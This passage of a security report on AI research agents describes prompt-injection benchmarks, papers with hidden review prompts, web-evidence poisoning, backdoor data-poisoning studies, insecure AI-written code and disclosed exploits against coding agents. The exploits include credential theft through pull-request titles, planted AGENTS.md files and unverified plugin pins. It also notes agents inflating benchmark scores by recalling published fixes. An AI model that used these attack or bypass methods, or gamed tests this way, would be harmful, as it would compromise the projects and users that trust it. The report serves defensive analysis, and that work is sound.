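The same model can appear to resist nearly all attacks in one test and do very poorly in another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the public contest, did much worse against a Gray Swan set of "very strong" attacks. VentureBeat found similar variation between tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, and later reported the results of adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8.

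| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest, average over all attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks, 1 attempt / 100 attempts | 4.7% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt / 200 attempts, no safeguards | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
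| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 1 attempt, without / with safeguards | 7.03% / 2.09% |

Some of the spread in results comes from differences in the attacks. A contest average includes clumsy first tries, which a benchmark made from successful attacks leaves out. Coding results appear to get worse between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but the attacker may have improved, so these two figures alone can't show that the model became more vulnerable.

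Results also depend on the number of attempts and how the test counts them. A test can report the success rate per attempt or the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. The second measure is more useful for assessing the risk from a saboteur who needs only one way in, provided the project doesn't notice the earlier failed attempts.

The software around the model can change the result just as much. In the planting stage of AutoRedClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 62.0% of cases inside OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, and 6.0% inside SeClaw, which was designed for security. But SeClaw also completed fewer of users' tasks, 50.0% compared with 76.0% for OpenClaw.

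Different tests can even rank the same models differently. Sol did worst of the three GPT-5.6 variants in OpenAI's indirect tests, but was the most robust of the three on Gray Swan's benchmark. Some tests that report an "attack success rate" also involve no injection. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents carry out harmful requests that come directly from the user. Its defence reduced that rate from 67.4% to 43.6%, but we can infer little from this about whether an agent would follow instructions that a stranger had put in a file.

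A buyer choosing between two products should compare only results from the same test, with the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards. Someone assessing a laboratory would need a test of the laboratory's own set-up, because its internal agents may have different tools and permissions from the public product.

### The attacker nobody has tested

None of these tests measured attacks by a state's intelligence service on a laboratory's internal agents. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers usually know less about the agent's situation than their contestants did. That is reasonable for ordinary criminals, but a state with an informant inside the project might know just as much, and it could spend a year on the problem, compared with the contestants' three weeks. It could also spread its text over several documents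 and adapt over many turns, which the contest's rules didn't allow.

Other differences favour the laboratory. Its monitors may stop a hijacked agent before it takes a harmful action, whereas the contest had no such monitor. Most of the tests also count one harmful action as success, but corrupting a training run might take several consistent changes that survive weeks of review. The chance of successful sabotage could therefore be far below the chance of hijacking an agent once. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences, so the published rates can't simply be adjusted to estimate a state attacker's success rate.

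Laboratories also use agents to maintain the tests. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, under time pressure before releasing Opus 4.6, used the model through Claude Code to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems that measure it, but saw no significant risk in this case. A saboteur who hijacked an agent doing this work might have the same influence.

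## Papers, datasets and repositories as carriers of hidden instructions

A research agent has less room to distrust what it reads than an email agent, which can do most of its job while treating every email as suspect. People use research agents to find unfamiliar work by strangers and act on it, so blocking outside papers and code would defeat the purpose.

A plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL, can still protect actions outside the research itself, such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research, as Luo, Chen and colleagues point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026). It is also hard for the user to notice a problem, since the agent reads many pages the user will never open.

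### Papers

Almost any researcher can post a paper on a preprint server such as arXiv without peer review. An agent takes methods, settings and results from such papers, and these influence which experiments the project runs next. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that an instruction in a paper could bias an AI-written literature summary towards the attacker's preferred conclusion without leaving an obvious trace.

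Researchers have already hidden instructions in papers, though to get favorable peer reviews rather than for sabotage. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding messages in arXiv manuscripts for any AI model a peer reviewer might use. The messages were in white or microscopic type, which a person would miss but a language model could still read. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than Nikkei Asia. Ten contained an instruction to give a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three had a detailed outline for the review, in which every weakness had to be minor and easy to fix.

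Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers but considers the count of 18 a lower bound. Authors could hide text in the version they send for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

One author of a paper containing hidden instructions planned to withdraw it. Another defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who were using AI improperly. Lin rejects that defence because the instructions always favoured the authors, whereas instructions meant as a trap could have told the AI to review a completely different paper. Publishers had no common policy. Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use with disclosure. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every submission an AI-generated review alongside the human ones, starting with its 2026 conference.

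Lin cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which hidden text raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Newer models also resist plain hidden commands much better, so the 2024 scores are probably a poor guide to how a laboratory's agents would behave now.

Lin also describes a simple defence, which compares the text that software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. This should catch writing that people can't see, but it can't detect a false claim in visible text.

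### Web pages, and false evidence without instructions

Anyone can publish a web page or add to forum and question-and-answer pages that search engines already rank highly. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, WARP, that changed only about 13 words on one such page. In simulated runs, open-source research agents retrieved the altered page 57–76% of the time and cited it in 38–51% of their reports.

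An attacker may not need an instruction. Luo and colleagues built a closed test web in which an agent compared five fictitious products in each of 20 consumer categories and recommended one. The attacker could add three pages to try to get the agent to recommend the third-best product. The table shows how often this worked, with 100 runs for each figure. Without the added pages, the agent always chose the best product.

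| Content of the three planted pages | Attacker's product chosen, many genuine pages | Attacker's product chosen, few genuine pages |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the attacker's product | 0% | 6% |
| The same praise, plus an instruction to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| An invented criterion on which the product leads | 16% | 28% |

For the invented criterion, the researchers planted three pages. One was a buying guide that agreed with the mainstream ranking and didn't mention the attacker's product, but said that most reviews overlook an important measure, which the researchers had made up. The other two reported that the attacker's product led on this measure. In most runs the agent then searched for the measure by name, and at least 96% of the reports mentioned it. Genuine reviews contradicted the direct praise but not the claims about the invented measure, because none of them discussed it.

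Standard defences did little. A detector removed every page that contained an instruction to AI, but it flagged none of the pages about the invented criterion, because they contained no instructions. Discarding searches that strayed too far from the original question didn't help either. Telling the agent to cross-check its sources reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8% on two of the models. But in runs without an attack, the agent found the best product only 86.2% of the time, down from 100%, mostly because it sometimes recommended nothing.

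Choosing a power station differs greatly from machine-learning research, where an agent can often test a claim by running an experiment. The three models also ran without extended reasoning, and they responded very differently. DeepSeek's model mentioned the invented measure in every report, but the measure rarely determined its ranking. Still, an AI project has to choose which experiments to run, and a false criterion could influence that choice before any testing. Luo and colleagues also reviewed 34 earlier studies and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial research product.

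### Repositories, datasets and model pages

Anyone can publish a code repository, and strangers can usually file problem reports or propose changes to other people's. An agent takes code, installation steps and settings from a repository and may run them within minutes, so there is less time for anyone to intervene than with a paper. (The software packages that a repository installs can be poisoned too.)

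None of these studies tested agents that replicate papers or do machine-learning engineering. The closest evidence is probably the coding part of the Gray Swan contest, which used copies of libraries for training language models. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, which are harder to spot than something unrelated, like a sudden request for payroll data.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face let anyone with an account upload a dataset or a model, with a page describing it. An agent learns from a dataset's page what the columns mean, how to load the data and which records to leave out. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* gives an example in which text in a dataset's introductory file causes an agent to silently drop inconvenient rows, which could easily pass for ordinary data cleaning. A model's page may recommend settings for running it. If those settings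 are wrong, a project that compares the model with its own model could get a misleading result.

### Data that acts after training

An injected instruction takes effect when an agent reads it, and it works only if that agent has useful permissions at the time. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so the effect appears when someone uses the trained model, perhaps months later. Deleting the data at that point doesn't undo the change. The attacker usually aims to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

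An attacker may need surprisingly few documents to poison a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They report that 100 poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 were at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

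The backdoor in that experiment only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would work on larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also thinks an attacker would find it easier to produce enough documents than to get them into the training data.

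A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so the company's own machines could set off the backdoor without the attacker doing anything further. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

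That attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, over 200 times as much as the 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues also report some success at a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of the 250 documents. So an attacker can apparently plant more than gibberish with that little poison, though much less reliably.

Attackers can use public comment sections to get documents into training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when text was extracted from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to select training data. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000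 pages to get 250 documents into the data. This is laborious but possible with automated posting.

Evidence conflicts on how model size affects these attacks. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of it after later training. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so neither trend can safely be extrapolated to them.

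Datasets for later training are much smaller, so each poisoned example has more effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90% when the trigger was present, after poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Those 90 poisoned examples were part of a set of 24,500. Developers usually curate this data privately, but an agent that adds a public dataset to it could let an outsider poison it. An injection could also help a poisoning attack by steering a data-cleaning agent into accepting poisoned examples that a filter would have removed.

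### A hypothetical example

Suppose a project asks an agent whether a newly published method would make training cheaper. The paper is genuine, but a saboteur has gained control of the code repository it links to. The agent trusts the repository because it trusts the paper, although nobody has checked that the same people still control both. In the repository's notes, the saboteur recommends changing a training setting along with the method, supposedly for compatibility. The agent tests both changes in a short trial, gets normal results and proposes adding the changes to the project's shared configuration. A reviewer approves them because the trial went well. The agent that launches the next large run uses the new setting because it trusts anything the project has approved.

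The saboteur never needed a credential from the project, and every agent stayed within its permissions.

Ordinary review would probably catch a cruder attempt. A reviewer should notice a change to a file that has nothing to do with the method, and a setting that crashes training would fail in the trial. Someone who compared the proposed change with the paper might also ask why the paper never mentions the setting.

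A plausible setting with a small or delayed effect is much harder to catch. The reviewer sees the change and the agent's summary, but usually not the text that persuaded the agent. An AI reviewer that follows the link for context will read the same notes and may well reach the same conclusion. The agent's full history would show where the setting came from, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Dividing the work, as CapScope does, would stop the agent that reads the repository from editing the configuration, but that agent could still report the false recommendation as a finding, and another agent could act on it.

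The best check is to run the method with and without the extra setting. This takes little compute at small scale, but if the damage appears only in a large run, the comparison could use about as much compute as the run it is meant to protect. A project could at least require this comparison for any setting that came from an outside source and that nobody on the team can explain.

None of these studies reports an attack like this on an AI laboratory. The people who hid text in their papers wanted good reviews, and the poisoning experiments used models that the researchers had trained themselves. A laboratory might not recognise such an attack, because the result could look like a promising method that failed at scale.

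## Experiments on the security of AI-written code

An outsider can exploit an agent's work without steering it, because code that the agent writes in good faith may still contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker read data, run commands or crash a system. Human programmers leave vulnerabilities too, so the attack surface grows only if agents leave more of them. The main benchmarks measure how often agents' code is vulnerable, but they include no human results on the same tasks.

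### Code that works but isn't secure

Early studies tested short completions. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The figure is mostly of historical interest because Copilot completed a few lines at a time back then. *BaxBench* (2025) tested whole programs with 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. Even the leading models of the time produced applications that an attacker could exploit.

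*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on existing open-source projects. Each of the 186 tasks in its benchmark, SusVibes, is a request for a feature that a human programmer once wrote insecurely and someone later repaired. The best-performing agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57.0% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 11.8%. In one case it wrote a password check that worked but returned early for accounts with no usable password. The difference in timing would let an outsider find out which usernames exist.

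The choice of tasks rules out a fair comparison with people because the first human-written version was insecure in every task, so the original programmers would have scored zero.

Newer models do better on these tasks. In June 2026 the best secure score on the *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard run by the security company Endor Labs, was 24%. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place for both working code and secure code, according to Endor Labs. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, found that agents had inflated their scores by recalling the published repair or finding traces of it in their workspace, so some of the apparent progress may not be real. Because Endor Labs now leaves some tasks out of its scores, they aren't strictly comparable with the original 11.8%.

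Wu and colleagues built a broader test, LSCBench, from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They removed the code around each vulnerability and asked six recent agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks: rewriting a function, a whole file, and a large part of the project. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. In 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent wrote code that met both conditions.

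Wu and colleagues chose places where someone had already made a mistake, and for the public vulnerabilities they favoured the harder cases, so their result does not show that three-quarters of agents' everyday code is vulnerable. They also noticed that some agents, most often the one running Fable 5, reproduced the original open-source code from memory, including the flaw. This should worry a project with determined enemies, because an attacker who recognises the code could look up how others had exploited it.

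Other tests give much better results. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts on 48 tasks. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap between 25% and 87%, so neither number is a good general measure of how secure AI-written code is.

Asking for secure code can help a lot. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder to every task, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and almost as much of its code worked as before. Two other models gained 15 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one. In the 48-task test, a security instruction raised the score by only 1.2 points, because more of the code was secure but less of it worked. A self-evaluating system that the same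 paper proposes reached 93.3%.

Wu and colleagues hid their security tests from the agents. An agent that could run such tests would probably do better, since it could revise its code until it passed. But someone would first have to think of the attack to test for.

### Flaws that spread by imitation

Agents usually add to existing code, and they imitate it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects and set each task in two versions of the same project. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other.

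GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of attempts when the surrounding code was secure and in 42.0% when it was insecure. The average gap across five agents, including agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. In a separate test on web applications, where the agent didn't need the surrounding code, insecure surrounding code lowered the score by only 3.4 points compared with having none. Warnings about copying bugs reduced the effect in the C and C++ projects but didn't remove it.

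When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They evidently knew enough to avoid many of these mistakes, so a separate review step should catch a good number of them. (A review by the model that wrote the code may still miss what it missed the first time.)

Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, but they note that planted vulnerable code would exploit the same tendency of agents to imitate existing code. An attacker who got a subtly unsafe function into a library that a project has copied could wait for agents to repeat the pattern in code the attacker never touched. Secure neighbouring code had the opposite effect, improving agents' web applications by 4.4 points on average, so cleaning up old code should make new code safer.

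### Training code is a different target

Most of these benchmarks concern software that receives requests from strangers. Code for training a model runs mainly inside a private cluster, where an outsider may have no way to send it anything. Many of the security flaws that the benchmarks test for would be harmless there, or at least much harder to reach.

Some would still matter. The table gives LSCBench's results by type of weakness, pooled over the six agents, and lists places where an AI project might have the same problem.

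| Type of weakness | Working and secure solutions | Where an AI project might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | Low-level code written for speed |
| File and path handling | 24.3% | Unpacking downloaded datasets |
| Injection of commands or queries | 23.9% | Scripts that launch jobs |
| Unsafe loading of saved data | 19.0% | Opening model files from other developers |
| Access control | 18.3% | Internal dashboards and job schedulers |
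| Exposure of information | 0.7% | Logs and error messages |

Unsafe loading is perhaps the type of vulnerability most relevant to a frontier project. In one task, an agent running Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a loader that creates whatever kinds of object a file specifies. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the restricted loader. A project that opens datasets and models from the public regularly has to choose between these kinds of loader, although LSCBench had only seven vulnerabilities of this type.

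Wu and colleagues think agents do best where the defence is part of writing the code well, such as checking that data fits in the space reserved for it. Agents do worst where the defence depends on an unstated policy, such as who may see which record. Internal research tools seem likely to have many unstated policies, because their builders assume that only colleagues can reach the tools. That assumption fails once an outsider hijacks an agent inside the network.

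A mistake in training code can also do damage without being a vulnerability in the usual sense. For example, an error in how the code weights or shuffles data might weaken the finished model. None of these benchmarks tests for such mistakes.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend a software package that nobody has published. An attacker who predicts the invented name can publish malicious code under it in a public registry, and the code then runs on the machine of anyone who follows the recommendation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Victims trust the package because the model recommended it and the registry lists it.

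Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 recommended software packages that don't exist. They asked 16 models around 40,000 programming questions and collected over a million package recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, so commercial models had barely improved, though the one open model had caught up with them. All five models had 104 invented names in common. This could help an attacker who can't query a project's internal model, because a name that all five public models invent is a reasonable guess for the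 internal model too.

Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of them carried malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so the other registrations may not be attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Churilov tested models answering questions, not agents installing packages. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right one, but it gets no such error once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. Half of the names their detector flagged were already in Python's public registry as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so checking that a package exists would miss many bad ones. A frontier project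 could avoid most of the risk by letting agents install only packages from an approved list, though this would make it somewhat harder for researchers to try new ones.

### Who still reads the code

Human review used to catch some of these flaws before release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it enters the codebase. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the earlier level.

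The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

The merge rate declined gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither is a good measure of security. The merge rate may have stayed high only because reviewers became more lenient. Developers revert changes that cause visible problems, and a vulnerability usually causes none until someone exploits it. Most of the working solutions in Wu et al.'s tests were vulnerable, and a team could have merged them and kept them for years.

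Studies of open-source projects differ on how much review agents' code receives. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read them without leaving a comment. Yet *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether a human or an agent had written it. Both can be true if a few busy projects account for most of the unreviewed changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans.

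*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on AI research. It reports more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, with far fewer still for automated accounts. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His remark fits the trend, but it can't establish how a whole laboratory works.

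### Fewer flaws per line, more flaws in total

Even if agents write safer code than people, a project that uses them could end up with more security flaws, because agents may also write more code. Suppose people would write 100,000 lines with one flaw per 1,000 lines, for a total of 100 flaws. If agents instead write 300,000 lines at half that rate, the total is 150.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, flaws per pull request would have had to fall by about 68% to keep the number of new flaws constant. Flaws per line would probably have had to fall further, because the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

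Weaker review makes this worse. If reviewers catch 60% of the 100 flaws in human-written code, 40 survive. If they can catch only 40% of the 150 flaws in agent-written code, 90 survive. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding and using each surviving flaw, the chance of at least one success rises from about 33% to about 60%.

These inputs are invented, and real ones could give the opposite result. Much of the extra code may be tests and short-lived scripts that no outsider can reach, and agents can also find and repair old flaws. To know how its own exposure changed, a project would have to count the vulnerabilities that remain in code an attacker can reach, before and after it handed the work to agents. Neither the benchmarks nor the company's merge and revert rates provide that count.

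## Flaws disclosed in coding agents, agent frameworks and sandboxes

Security researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the vendor and publish it weeks or months later, often with a working demonstration. The demonstration proves that the attack works on one version of a product with one set of settings, but not that anyone else has used it or that it would work at an organisation with different settings. Many flaws also receive a number in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under a scheme called CVSS. The score mainly reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, so a flaw can score 10 even if no one has exploited it.

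The CVE catalogue is also a poor guide to how many flaws coding agents have. *BadVibes*, a 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference, covered command injection, in which crafted input gets a program to run an extra command. It reported four such flaws in Claude Code and nine in Cursor, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Kiro. Only two of the 13, both in Claude Code, had CVE numbers.

Many of the companies that publish these findings sell protection against such flaws. The success rates they report and their claims about how many organisations are exposed deserve more caution than the flaws themselves, most of which vendors have confirmed or fixed.

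### Strangers' text in the build pipeline

Many software projects run an agent in their build pipeline that reads each new problem report or pull request, including those from strangers. The machine running the agent often holds the project's credentials. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed Comment and Control, an attack on three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

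A hostile title on a pull request made Anthropic's code-review agent run commands, extract credentials and publish them as though they were a security finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Google's agent revealed a complete API key, which lets its holder use a service in the owner's name. The attack on Copilot used text that GitHub doesn't display, and it got past a filter for secrets and a network firewall. Someone at the target had to assign the report containing that text to Copilot, but the other two agents started automatically. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker didn't need a server, because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys.

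According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub's build service doesn't by default give secrets to pull requests from forks, which are copies of a project that outsiders control. A stranger's pull request can reach a project's keys only if the project configures the service differently. But an AI reviewer normally needs at least one key, to call its own model, so projects that want automatic reviews have a reason to do so.

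All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked one command the attack had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan objects that the agents kept nearly all their tools, although a security reviewer needs only a few. He thinks the attack on Anthropic's reviewer would still work with different text, but he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix.

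A second set of demonstrations went further by targeting the AI companies' own public repositories. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran there in the default configurations those companies ship. He showed the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

Anthropic's pipeline put each command through 23 checks for hidden commands. The checks treated one part of a command as harmless text, but the program that ran the command treated it as the name of another program to start (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged still got secrets out, using commands that could only read files and so needed no approval, and later through public download counts on Hugging Face. He told Help Net Security that each patch closed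 the specific hole, but that he could also tell from it where to look next (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026).

Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the process in which it ran commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. Google rated the flaw's severity 10. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Google also changed what the agent trusts when it runs without a person present, even though this broke some users' existing setups.

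OpenAI's workflow used Codex in two stages that shared a folder. An attacker could get the first stage to write instructions into AGENTS.md, which the second, more privileged stage then loaded as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of these vulnerabilities. The patches cover the vendors' products and repositories, but another organisation with the same two-stage workflow would have to separate the stages itself.

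Meged's attacks reached pipeline machines and credentials, not training clusters. They matter to a frontier AI project because a pipeline that releases a coding agent affects everyone who installs the agent, and the laboratory's own staff are probably among its heaviest users. Someone who could publish an altered release might get into the laboratory that way. Nobody has shown this at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, describes a hijackable agent that also sorted problem reports for Cline, an open-source coding tool, and an attacker later tampered with a Cline release.

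### Files that agents treat as orders

Most coding agents can't tell who wrote the instruction files they load. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security showed that a website could exploit this without any help from the user. Browsers will save a file to the Downloads folder without asking, so the website can put an AGENTS.md file there. Operating systems warn people before running a downloaded program, but the warning doesn't cover plain text files. A coding agent that starts in that folder will then treat the contents of AGENTS.md as instructions.

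Instructions planted in a file in the Downloads folder led Codex to change its own settings and then install a malicious package in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session also ran the attacker's command, whatever project was open. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Codex refused a short request to install the same package, but it followed the file, which was long and read like dull engineering guidelines.

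Claude Code resisted that approach better, so the researchers wrote a different file for it, with instructions to send its requests through the attacker's server, described as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code complied about half the time, and each request carried the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code on the machine during the same session. The two agents faced different attacks with different aims, so 90% and 50% don't measure how much safer one is than the other.

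Forever found one of these files on a customer's computer, where the company's software had blocked the installation of the package. Nobody knew how the file had got there. A single case is little evidence of how common such files are, but it means that somebody outside a research team has tried the method. Forever also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. An agent could therefore visit the page that drops the file and later follow the file's instructions, with no person involved.

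Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That seems too strong, since a vendor could make the agent ask before it obeys a file from the web, or refuse to load instruction files from Downloads. Neither measure would help with a hostile file in a repository that a developer has deliberately copied, which is the more likely route into an AI project.

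Unattended runs are more exposed because nobody is there to approve the agent's actions. Backslash Security demonstrated an instruction-file attack on Codex that depended on the agent's mode. The text it used no longer works, but Backslash says that Codex's safety checks still vary with the mode. It advises against running the unattended mode on any repository the user didn't write, which is hardly practical for a research agent that reproduces other people's papers.

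NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, showed that a malicious software package could plant instructions for Codex in an AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA acknowledges that such an attacker can already run some code on the machine, so the instructions may not add much access. A saboteur would probably still prefer this method to running an unknown program, because a change that Codex makes under a developer's name looks like ordinary work.

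### Plugins that change after approval

Developers extend coding agents with plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace can guard against later tampering by pinning a plugin, which means recording a fingerprint of the exact version that someone reviewed. The agent should then install only that version.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the approved version of a pinned plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still looked intact. The security company AIR found the flaw in May 2026, reported it to the vendors in June and published it in September as Plugin4Shell. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default,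 so a developer who had installed a reviewed plugin months earlier could receive a malicious version without doing anything.

An attacker could publish a useful plugin and wait for people to adopt it, or take over the repository of a plugin that people already use. AIR had tried the first approach in earlier research, and its plugin spread to more than 26,000 agents before being pulled. It also reported finding 925 skills hijacked from their original maintainers, with a reach of 134,000 agents. AIR has shown that takeovers happen and that the pin could be bypassed, but it hasn't reported an attacker who did both, though it describes the whole chain as "proven end to end".

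Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not fixed Copilot when AIR published. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own site blocks the trick. However, Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which allow it. Google has retired Gemini CLI without a fix and advises people to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

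Even a pin that works covers only what is in the repository. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin may direct the agent to use an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol standard. Whoever runs the server can change what it returns at any time without changing a file that a reviewer would see. A plugin's scripts are a separate problem because they run with the user's full permissions and are not checked by a model. Red Hat notes that a few added lines that send a credential to an outside address can look like a routine change to logging.

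### Error reports and messages

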